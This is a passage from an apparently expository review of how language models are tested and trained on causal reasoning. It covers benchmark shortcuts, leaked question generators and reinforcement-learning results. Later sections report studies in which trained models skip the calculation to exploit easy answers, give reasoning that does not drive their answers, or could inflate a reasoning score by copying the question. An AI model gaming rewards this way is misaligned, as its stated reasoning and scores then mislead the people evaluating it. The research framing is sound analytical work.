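1. It picks one of ten question types, a causal graph, a story to go with the graph, and a set of probabilities.
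2. It calculates the correct answer, which is always yes or no.
3. It turns all of this into English by filling in templates.

The program can produce new questions at any time, so nobody can memorise the test. Some versions replace the variables with nonsense words or use stories that contradict common sense.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reproduces a CLadder question about whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. Doctors assign the drug to some patients, but not everyone complies, and something unobserved affects both who takes it and who has freckles. Among patients not assigned the drug, 18% take it anyway and 30% have freckles. Among those assigned the drug, 59% take it and 29% have freckles.

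Nobody can adjust for a factor that nobody observed. But if the assignment has nothing to do with that factor, and affects freckles only through the drug, there is another way to estimate the effect:

effect of taking the drug = change in freckles ÷ change in drug-taking = (0.29 − 0.30) ÷ (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.02

The answer is therefore no. A model that reaches it this way has done some real causal inference, and recent models get most such questions right. Clarke and colleagues tested models on newly generated questions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 56%, GPT-4 scored 71%, and GPT-5.5 scored 95% when it reasoned before answering.

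### What a random forest can do

A quicker way to answer the freckles question is to compare its first two probabilities, 30% and 29%. The second is lower and the question asks about an increase, so the answer is no. This method works whenever assignment makes patients more likely to take the drug, and it requires no knowledge of the graph. Clarke and colleagues found that the same comparison gives the correct answer to nearly all of CLadder's questions about average effects, including some that list seven probabilities.

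Comparing only the outcome rates sometimes gives the wrong answer. CLadder's stories can be unrealistic, and in another question that Yu and Zhou print, assignment raises the share of patients with low cholesterol from 71% to 76% but lowers the share "having a sister" from 48% to 8%. The cholesterol rates alone suggest that having a sister makes low cholesterol more likely. The correct calculation divides the change in the cholesterol rate by the change in the share with a sister, 0.05 ÷ −0.40, which gives about −0.13, so the answer is no.

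Other question types reveal even more about the answer. For questions about collider bias, the program sets the answer from the phrasing, whatever the numbers are. The answer is "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects another, and "yes" if it asks whether it does *not*. These answers are causally correct, since selecting on a collider creates an association without an effect, but a model can answer every such question correctly just by checking for the word "not".

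To test how well such patterns alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a flowchart of small tests. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained phrases like "instead of" or "less likely". They did not give it the graph or the names of the variables. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from training.

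Language models can learn these patterns too. Four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of its questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, all scored above 94%, even though the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest. CLadder's questions have been copied into many public repositories, so the companies that train commercial models have probably collected some of them. Clarke and colleagues conclude that leading models most likely score high because they learned the program's patterns from training on these questions.

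### Questions with the essentials removed

The audit also tested whether models need the information that a causal calculation uses. When the researchers deleted the background and the description of the graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, and expected accuracy to drop to 50%, the level of chance. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above that level.

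A good reasoner would not necessarily do worse than this. About a quarter of the questions ask only for an overall probability or an association, which doesn't require a graph. In many of the others, a reader can infer the graph from the numbers. For example, anyone told that 59% of assigned patients took the drug, compared with 18% of the rest, can guess how assignment, drug and freckles are related. The audit also used CLadder's everyday stories, so a model could fill in a missing graph using information about smoking or vaccines from its training data.

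A model can score above 50% by guessing even when one number is missing, so 50% is the wrong benchmark in that case too. Suppose a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the second is deleted, the best strategy is to guess that the second was larger when the first is below 50% and smaller otherwise, which is right 75% of the time. Real CLadder numbers are not spread so evenly, but a model forced to say yes or no can still make a sensible guess from the remaining information.

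The results on the version with every probability deleted are harder to explain. Common sense still helps somewhat, and a few answers never depended on the numbers. But a model that got all 432 collider questions right and guessed the other 9,434 would score 52%, which accounts for only a small part of the margin. Whatever the models were doing, a question they can often answer without the necessary numbers is a poor test of whether they can use those numbers.

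The audit's most striking result came when the researchers deleted words from questions one at a time. GPT-5.2 answered one question about an overall probability correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. No method of calculation should be so sensitive to an irrelevant word. However, this version of GPT-5.2 appears to have answered without extended reasoning. When it could reason first, it scored 99% on questions of this type, so such failures could only have been rare.

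### Whether the models are using the same shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues show that a high CLadder score is not good evidence of causal reasoning. They also claim that the leading models probably succeed by exploiting surface patterns, but this needs separate evidence. If the models relied on the same patterns as the random forest, they should do well and badly on the same parts of the benchmark as it does. Readers can check this against the audit's results.

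| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Overall probability of an outcome | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Effect through an intermediate variable | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
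| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The two profiles differ most on the most informative questions. The forest did no better than chance on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where causes fully determine their effects, while both reasoning models got more than 93% of these right. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 30% of the collider bias questions, which have the easiest pattern in the test. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns from its training data would surely have learned this one.

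It is also hard to attribute GPT-5.5's higher scores with reasoning to exposure. The versions with and without reasoning presumably saw the same training data, yet reasoning raised the overall score by 13 points and the counterfactual score by 24. Working through a problem step by step would produce such a gain. Extra thought might also help a model recognise a familiar pattern, but it is less obvious why.

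None of this proves that the models reason causally. A language model may have found patterns that the forest's few features missed, and GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes about colliders, a basic concept in causal inference. Because of its leaks, CLadder cannot show whether the models reason causally.

A more decisive version of the deletion test would keep the numbers and change the graph. The hospital's undated table could be used for this, because the two graphs that fit it lead to opposite conclusions about the drug. A model that ignored the graph would give the same answer both times and be wrong once. Deleting the graph is a much weaker test when the question has only one plausible graph.

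### CounterBench and the fifty per cent problem

Clarke and colleagues found one more reason for doubt when their audit tested models on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions from another source (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). If models can reason about causes, they should do well on this similar test too. A simple question describes a chain of invented events, each causing the next, and asks whether the last would have occurred without the first. The correct answer is yes for exactly half of the questions in the set.

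The commercial models scored between 48.6% (GPT-3.5) and 52.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it. The random forest, which used word counts and phrases, scored 79.1%.

It is strange that several generations of models score almost the same, and that all of them fail at a puzzle on which two PhD students scored 97.75%. The prompt may be part of the explanation. In the benchmark's own paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 52.8% when asked for an answer without further instructions. It scored 75.8% when told to write down the causal graph, identify the type of question and then work out the answer, and 89.4% with the researchers' own prompt, which includes a worked example. Some models also gave the same answer to almost every question. GPT-4o mini did so throughout four of the five categories, which guarantees 50% on a balanced test.

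The audit's prompt asked for a single word, so a model that answers immediately had to do the whole chain of inference in one step. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from smaller models that could write out their reasoning: 76.0% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 82.8% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. A short set of hints, condensed from explanations of a few earlier mistakes, raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma from 68.7% to 84.9%. *FLEx* wrongly describes CounterBench as a test of resisting misleading instructions, so these figures need some caution, but they are consistent with the gains that Chen and colleagues found.

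The limit of a one-word answer should matter less for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which can think before answering, so its 50.3% remains unexplained. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, since people agreed with the answers and the forest could predict them. The model may have interpreted the questions differently. In ordinary English, "A causes B" allows B to have other causes, and if it does, we can't tell whether B would have happened without A. If the model read the questions this way and always answered "no" because it could not answer "it depends", it would score exactly 50%. This is only a guess, because the audit reports accuracy but not the share of yes answers. A quick look at the model's answers would confirm or refute it.

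Some evidence suggests that newer models hesitate in this way. In the counterfactual part of another test, *CausalT5k* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 59.5% right, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo got 71.5%. One of GPT-5.2's main errors was to say that the answer depended on further facts when the question had already settled it. Claude Haiku 3.5 got only 31% right and invented unsupported mechanisms in 34% of cases. Accuracy alone would not show whether a model was too cautious or made things up.

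The forest's 79.1% also undermines the comparison, because it means that many of CounterBench's answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions, even though Chen and colleagues balanced the labels within each category and level of difficulty. Balancing the labels stops a model from scoring well by always saying yes, but the model can still learn that questions with certain phrases usually have a certain answer. CounterBench therefore has the same kind of fault as CLadder and can't be used as a clean test for judging it.

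### Same words, different answer

Some researchers have tried to design tests in which surface patterns give the wrong answer. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) write pairs of similar questions about the same three events, with different causal relations and opposite correct answers. For example, in one question, heavy rain might flood a road and the flood might delay a bus, so the correct answer to "Does the rain affect the bus?" is yes. In the other, a storm might cause both the flood and the delay, so the correct answer to "Does the flood affect the bus?" is no. A model that has learned to answer yes whenever floods and late buses appear together will get the second question wrong.

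This design changes the graph and almost nothing else. It is especially difficult for a model fine-tuned on one half of a pair, because the most similar training example has the wrong answer for the other half. *CausalFlip* reports that methods that relied heavily on such matches failed, and that training on intermediate reasoning steps improved accuracy. But irrelevant text placed before those steps could still mislead a model that wrote them out. The best results came from a training method that gradually stops requiring the written steps, so the model must do more of the reasoning internally.

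Renaming the variables is simpler, and examiners can apply it to any existing test. Yu and Zhou replaced the variables' names with labels such as X1 and X2 in questions from CLadder and two tests of everyday causal reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE. The table gives the average scores of nine models with at least 70 billion parameters. The CLadder scores cover only questions about interventions.

| Test | Original names | Labels |
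|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% |

Yu and Zhou argue that because the facts and causal structure stayed the same, any drop in accuracy must come from reliance on familiar words. On CLadder, five smaller models lost the most accuracy on topics where people have strong prior beliefs. Their accuracy fell by 21 points in stories about vaccines and 12 in stories about smoking, but rose by 9 in stories about water. This fits the idea that the models answered partly from causal knowledge.

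But the renaming sometimes changed the question. In the freckles example, the facts refer to freckles as X3, but the final question asks whether the drug increases the chance of X2, which was the label for "treatment", so even a person who reasoned perfectly would have trouble answering it. In another question, the facts still mention people who "drink coffee", but the question asks about "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases became slightly ungrammatical, but say that this cannot explain the overall pattern. They point out that relabelling barely affected accuracy on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words. But their models were already close to chance on those questions, so there was little accuracy to lose.

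The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE have a more basic problem, which is that the researchers replaced *every* noun in those tests. For example, the question "What would have happened if a man had dropped a pillow on a stone floor instead of a glass?" would become "What would have happened if X1 had dropped X2 on X3 instead of X4?" The answer depends on what pillows and glasses are like, and the renamed question no longer contains that information, so a model could reasonably fail to answer it.

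Most of the models also had to answer with a single token or had their options scored directly, so they could not reason first. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. In the audit by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's nonsense-word questions, 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, and 94.7% on the everyday ones. Familiar names therefore have a large effect on models that answer immediately, but apparently very little on the best reasoning models. These results rule out reliance on familiar names as a shortcut for GPT-5.5, but not shortcuts that depend on numbers and phrasing.

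### Comparing models with people

Human performance is a useful standard alongside a score of 100%, since people make mistakes about causes too. Colliders, which are effects with more than one cause, are a well-known source of these mistakes. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. If the bell rings, the chance that the first coin landed heads is two thirds, because three outcomes ring the bell and two of them include heads on the first coin. If we then learn that the second coin landed heads, the chance falls to a half, because that coin already accounts for the bell. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people usually lower their estimates too little.

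Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave problems with this structure to more than 20 language models and compared their judgments with people's. Most of the models applied the stated rules more strictly than people did, and most did not share the human tendency to explain away too little. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem had not mentioned. This is an error when the problem lists every cause, but it would often be wise in ordinary life, where an event can have many possible causes.

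The result is hard to reconcile with a model that merely imitates what people say, because imitation should have reproduced their bias too. It also means that models and people can give different answers about a case without either miscalculating, if only one of the answers assumes that the list of causes is complete.

### From word problems to data

In all of these tests, the model gets a tidy description of the problem, whereas an analyst usually starts with a table of records and a vague question. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark built around the mistakes people make at that stage. It has 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 records, and covers 15 kinds of problem, such as confounding and selection on a collider. Each problem comes in five versions, from the easiest, which includes an instruction to adjust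 for a named confounder, to the hardest, which includes only the question of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

The researchers tested ten models in two ways. In one, the model read the raw data and answered. In the other, it wrote a program to analyse the data and then interpreted the results. Running code substantially improved the scores on every category of problem and narrowed the differences between models. Few people could estimate an adjusted effect by reading 500 rows, and the models' low scores without code partly reflect poor arithmetic. The scores with code are therefore the better measure of causal judgment.

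One of their examples shows that models can disregard data altogether. The researchers simulated records about a drink that either improved or damaged health, and tested each version under the names "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right half the time. GPT-4o and Gemini would have scored perfectly if tested only on the cases in which the name matched the effect. In a second example, with real data on Dutch research funding, every model tested reported gender bias or Simpson's paradox (a trend that reverses when the data are split into groups), but a careful analysis found evidence of neither. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but the label swap is easy to repeat on any system.

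Du and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and had three statisticians grade 150 of them to check its grading. Simulated data made the grading easier, because the researchers knew the true effects. CauSciBench draws many of its tasks from published research, which is messier, and requires a model to choose the variables and the method as well as calculate the result. A February 2026 benchmark, also based on real analyses, scores the plan separately from the final estimate. The model tested on it named the right general strategy far more often than it got every detail of the plan right.

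Those details can determine the result, as the timing of the nurses' notes did in the hospital example, and a test that gave credit for naming the strategy would miss such a mistake. However, using real studies as test material has drawbacks, because the published estimate may be wrong and a model that has read the paper may simply recall the answer.

Another alternative to yes-or-no questions is to ask open-ended ones. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put 220 what-if questions to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its scoring method turns each written answer into a graph of events and mechanisms, then marks both the graph and the explanation. The best model scored 64.6 out of 100. All the models did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable laws govern the consequences, than on other questions. A model cannot reach such a score by guessing, but the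 questions have no single correct answer. If someone asks how history would have gone without the printing press, a low mark may reflect a bad answer or one that the examiners had not thought of.

### A checklist for a sound test

Every test described here has at least one problem. Together, the tests suggest what to check before accepting a claim that a model can or cannot reason about causes. The same checks apply to tests in which the system runs its own experiments.

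1. **Keep the question generator private.** New questions from a public program are new only in their details. Clarke and colleagues suggest withholding both the program and its output, because a model can learn the patterns from either.

2. **Train a simple model on surface features and publish its score for each question type.** If a random forest gets 87%, a language model's 90% is unimpressive. The breakdown matters more than the average, since questions that defeat the simple model are the ones worth studying.

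3. **Remove or change the essential information.** Accuracy should fall when a question loses the facts that determine its answer. The examiner should work out how well a sensible guesser would do with what remains, and let the model say that it cannot tell. It is better still to change the graph so that the correct answer reverses.

4. **Rename the variables consistently.** A person should be able to solve the renamed question without having seen the original. If the answer depends on what the things are, as with the pillow and the glass, renaming destroys the question.

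5. **Repeat the result on an independent test.** The second test needs its own simple-model baseline, or a failure to transfer will be as hard to interpret as the CounterBench scores. Models should have room to reason, and the examiner should try more than one prompt, report how often each model said yes, and read some of the answers. When every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 scores 50%, the first thing to check is the test.

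## Training language models to reason about causes

A program that generates causal questions and computes their answers can supply training data as well as tests. But a model trained on this data may learn patterns in the program's questions instead of learning to reason about causes, as can happen with CLadder. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning unless the model also does well on questions with different wording, larger causal graphs or a different type of problem.

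Most of the training described here also gives the causal graph in the question, often with every equation or probability. This teaches a model to work out the consequences of a mechanism that someone else has already found. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to tell which graph produced the hospital's undated table.

### Teaching a rule by example

The simplest approach is to show a model many examples of one rule. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this with two rules in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*. One was transitivity, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The other was d-separation, the general rule for telling from a graph whether two variables are independent when certain others are held fixed.

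The training examples were simple chains and some noisy variations of them. The trained model could apply the rules to longer chains, chains in reversed order and graphs with branches. Memorised answers cannot explain success on chains longer than any in training. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on similar examples. Its scores rose significantly on Corr2Cause and on CLEAR, another causal benchmark (unrelated to CLEAR-3K). In some cases it beat GPT-4, a much larger model that is now old.

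A model trained this way also has the limits of the rule it learns. Transitivity is correct if "causes" means that a path of arrows leads from one variable to another. But such a path does not guarantee that changing the first variable will change the second, because effects can cancel, as they did in the exercise programme that left people's weight unchanged.

### Copying solutions and earning rewards

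Calculating the size of an effect takes several steps, and a language model can learn them in two main ways. Fine-tuning on worked solutions trains the model to reproduce each step, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model work out the steps itself.

GRPO is a common version of the second method. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect answer earns 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

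*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compares five training methods on one model with 14 billion parameters. Its question generator draws a random graph of ten variables, gives the variables sensible names, mismatched names or four-letter nonsense names, and calculates the answers to seven kinds of question about interventions and counterfactuals. Each answer is a yes or no and a number with four decimal places.

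The untrained model scored 27.2% on CaLM, an existing benchmark with questions of the same kinds. A short round of fine-tuning raised this to 51.0%, the starting point for all five methods. Further fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 70.2%. DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions, reached only 52.4% and about 57%. GRPO reached 93.5%, and PPO, a similar method that estimates the expected reward with a second network, reached about 92%. GRPO and PPO needed only questions and final answers at this stage, not worked solutions.

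To test transfer, Chen and colleagues had another model reword the questions. The models trained with GRPO and PPO averaged 85.7%, about seven points lower than on the original wording. Other versions left out the sentence that names the type of question, added two useless facts, or removed two necessary ones, in which case the model had to report that something was missing. The researchers conclude that the trained models coped well with altered and noisy questions. But all these versions derive from CaLM, and the training generator copies CaLM's construction method, so none of them is an independent test.

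The paper's main comparison is with OpenAI's o3, which scored 55.4% on CaLM. The comparison probably overstates how much causal reasoning the smaller model learned, because the answer key seems unreliable. In the only worked example printed, "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and nothing confounds the two. The question is whether, in the cases with low congestion, appearance would have been *more* likely to be high if congestion had been high. The chance would have fallen from 43.58% to 5.11%, so the correct answer is no. The key gives the answer as yes, with an effect of 0.3847, because the formula subtracts in the wrong direction for this question.

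If CaLM's questions of this type have the same fault, correct reasoning will lower a model's score on them and training on the faulty key will raise it. The scores fit this explanation, since the three strongest untrained models got 74% to 84% on average effects but only 22% to 32% on this type. The first short round of fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on one type of counterfactual from 1.4% to 78.8%, which is another sign that the benchmark rewards familiarity with its conventions.

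### Which models benefit from reinforcement learning

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity of everyday language by giving the model, in each question, a complete causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables and every probability needed to calculate the answer. The model must then find the distribution of one variable after an observation, after an intervention, or after both (a counterfactual). An answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.01 of the true distribution.

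Giving the solver the whole mechanism changes which level is hardest. For an intervention, the solver fixes one variable and works forward along the arrows. For an association, it usually must also work backward from the observed value to its likely causes, so associations are harder than interventions. For a counterfactual, it works backward to find out what chance contributed in this case, then forward through the altered graph.

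The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,000 questions from one level at a time. They trained some models with GRPO, allowing them to reason before answering, and fine-tuned others to answer immediately. The test graphs were new, and the main results exclude questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference.

| Level and model size | Reasoning, before training | Reasoning, after reinforcement learning | Immediate answer, after fine-tuning |
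|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, 3 billion | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Intervention, 7 billion | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| Intervention, 32 billion | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Association, 3 billion | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Association, 7 billion | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Association, 32 billion | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| Counterfactual, 3 billion | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Counterfactual, 7 billion | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
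| Counterfactual, 32 billion | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

For the two larger models, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on associations and interventions but not on counterfactuals. For the smallest model, it did not beat fine-tuning at any level. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning where the model could already solve a fair share of the questions.

The way GRPO works helps explain this. Lu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts per question. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will get at least one right 97% of the time, but a model with a 1% chance will do so only 28% of the time. When every attempt is wrong, the model can learn only from the fifth of the reward that depends on the answer's format.

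Before training, the smallest model tried to work through the probabilities in about two thirds of its solutions to intervention questions, but afterwards it skipped the calculation in 80% of them. Its score on the smallest problems rose from 24% to 90%, probably because the answer to such a problem is often a number printed in the question, while its score on medium-sized problems fell from 10.4% to 8.6%.

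The gap between the two kinds of training was widest on complex questions. The next table groups the questions by how many variables matter to the answer. For interventions, small means one or two variables, medium means three or four, and large means five to ten. For associations, the ranges are one to three, four to six, and seven to ten.

| Questions, model size and training | Small | Medium | Large |
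|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 91.6% | 58.6% |
| Intervention, 7 billion, fine-tuning | 99.1% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| Intervention, 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 100.0% | 99.4% | 85.6% |
| Intervention, 32 billion, fine-tuning | 99.7% | 45.9% | 22.1% |
| Association, 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 68.2% | 43.3% |
| Association, 32 billion, fine-tuning | 74.3% | 29.3% | 23.5% |

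Part of this gap arises because the fine-tuned models could not write out their reasoning, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. To separate the two factors, the researchers had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each training question 32 times, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions. Its score on interventions rose from 51.0% to 75.8%, over half the gain from reinforcement learning. On large problems, however, it reached only 21.6%, compared with 58.6% with reinforcement learning.

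### The skills that improved

The researchers read some of the solutions themselves and had another language model, o4-mini, classify 80 per level. One of the two main improvements they found was a better order of calculation. Suppose ten variables form a chain and we want the probability that the last one is 1. A single sum over the other nine has 512 terms, each a product of ten numbers. Working along the chain one variable at a time takes nine short sums. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model used this step-by-step method in 98% of its solutions to large intervention problems, up from 40%.

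The same model also made fewer errors of principle, such as treating an intervention as an observation or assuming that two dependent variables were independent. The share of solutions with such an error fell from 40% to 16% on interventions and from 68% to 50% on associations. Copying mistakes became less common, but arithmetic mistakes declined only a little. The classifications are rough; the paper's first author agreed with o4-mini on only 25 of 30 judgments about errors of principle.

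Some of these skills carried over between levels. After training only on associations, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 97.5% on interventions, as well as it did when trained on interventions directly. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on counterfactuals scored only 13.6% on them, but its score on interventions rose from 51.0% to 86.3%. It could still earn rewards in training because the answers to many counterfactual questions barely depend on the observation or the intervention. When the test included such questions, its score was 66.2%. The model apparently learned to calculate probabilities but not to reason about counterfactuals.

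The solutions the researchers read support this. In them, no model of any size tried to infer the chance factors behind what had happened, which was the first step in calculating the tutored student's score. Adding a description of the correct method to the prompt made little difference. On simpler counterfactuals from CLadder, with three or four variables and no chance in the equations, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 99.7% after training, but it had already scored 99.0% before. Reinforcement learning improved methods the models already used but did not lead them to discover the correct method for the harder problems.

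### Training on causal simulators

A simulator can supply the correct answers to counterfactual questions, which real data usually cannot. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) have a language model write structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still runs. Running the program with one variable changed then gives the answer to a what-if question.

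Researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on programs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. For each question, the model wrote a solution, and the researchers kept it for fine-tuning only if the program confirmed the answer. Training moved from programs with two variables to four, six and eight, with the improved model writing the solutions at each new size. This worked better than training only on the easiest or hardest programs, or having the original model write all the solutions at the start. Training on more questions also helped, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off in the range they tried.

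The test programs had up to ten variables, and the model had to predict every variable, which made lucky guesses less likely. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
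| Qwen3, 4 billion, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

About half of the gain carried over to medical programs, which the model never saw in training, so part of the improvement was specific to the training programs. Qwen3, a newer model of similar size with no causal training, did better than the trained model on the medical programs, so general progress in language models can help more than this kind of specialised training. Astorga and colleagues describe the comparisons as reference points only, since the models did not use equal computing power.

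The training also helped with medical systems described in ordinary language. A model trained on code did better on these than one trained on verbal descriptions of the nonsense programs, and training on code and then on descriptions worked best. Code presumably makes it easier to learn how a change passes from one variable to the next. The trained model also improved on outside tests, including altered school math problems.

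Simulated answers have two weaknesses as training material. First, they are correct for the program, which may not match the system it is supposed to represent. When a 7-billion-parameter model translated a clinical scale for stroke severity into code step by step, only 52 of 100 attempts were right, though the main training programs came from GPT-5, a much stronger model. Second, counterfactual answers are marked leniently. If several histories fit the observation and lead to different outcomes, any of those outcomes counts as correct. For the hospital patient who took the drug and recovered, both "would have recovered without it" and "would not have" could earn full marks. Training therefore does not reward a model for recognizing that the evidence leaves the question open.

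### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

If a model is rewarded only for its final answer, a bad argument earns as much as a good one that reaches the same answer. Asked whether the hospital's drug helps, a model could reply "yes, because more of the treated patients recovered". The reason is false, but if severity came before treatment, the "yes" is correct and earns the reward. A model is less likely to be right by luck when the reward requires an exact number. Even then, it may settle on its answer before it starts writing, so that the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

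Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure both problems. Causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, shows how much the text affects the model's own answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record p(k), the probability of the answer it originally gave. They compare p(k) with p(T), the probability after the full text of T tokens:

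CIR = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first token onward, CIR is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the text and 90% for the rest, JS is about 0.37 in the first half (using natural logarithms) and zero afterwards, so CIR is about 0.18. The researchers call the measure causal because cutting the text is an intervention.

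Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer for an outside reader. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and show the remaining text to a second language model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, especially for yes-or-no questions, where the two answers can easily match by chance.

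Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on each of 40 puzzle tasks, few of which concern causes. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also trained a version that had to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, it did about as well as the version that reasoned, or slightly better, so the reasoning on those tasks evidently did not produce the correct answers.

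They tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few expert explanations before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero, 64 explanations raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Larger sets generally improved final accuracy too. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which increased both measures without reducing accuracy and required no expert explanations. A model could artificially raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such copies.

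Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is true. A model that wrongly adjusted the hospital's figures for severity could still score high on both, because its answer could depend entirely on that argument and a reader could easily follow it. A later section covers a different kind of reward, which scores the stated mechanism against the true one.

### A claimed limit on fine-tuning

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that some training methods cannot work for causal discovery, however much data they use. Their kernel obstruction theorem covers fine-tuning, DPO and learning from examples in a prompt. It treats a model as a system that turns each question and possible answer into a list of numbers, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum. For a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the theorem states:

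score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

B limits the size of the weights, and κ limits the length of the feature lists. δ measures how different the two lists are, and is zero if they point in the same direction. Suppose B is 10 and κ is 1. If δ is 0.02, the scores can differ by at most 10 × √0.04 = 2. If δ is 0.0002, they can differ by at most 0.2. At that δ, a model that needs a difference of 1 to choose reliably would need a B of at least 50.

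The bound is mostly simple geometry, since a weighted sum cannot separate two nearly identical lists unless the weights are large. It needs one repair, because the proof drops a term that is zero only when the two lists have the same length. If one list points the same way as the other but is half as long, δ is zero and the theorem implies that the scores are equal, but with κ = 1 and B = 10 they could differ by 5.

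A larger concern is that the theorem may not describe real fine-tuning. It assumes lazy training, in which the features barely change and the model only learns new weights for them. Networks can also learn new features, which could make the two lists diverge. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge this possibility but don't report measuring whether it happened in their fine-tuned models, which were trained with three passes through 1.3 million examples.

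Even under lazy training, the obstacle grows slowly. They estimate that δ shrinks as questions get longer, because the part that determines the answer becomes a smaller share of the text. In their data, the average description grows from 112 tokens for 7 variables to 1,149 for 24. If the decisive part stays the same length, their formula implies that B must grow by a factor of √(1,149 ÷ 112), or about 3.2. That could make training harder, but hardly impossible. The argument also isn't specific to causes, since it would apply to any long document in which one word, such as "not", reverses the answer.

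### A Bayesian loop around a frozen model

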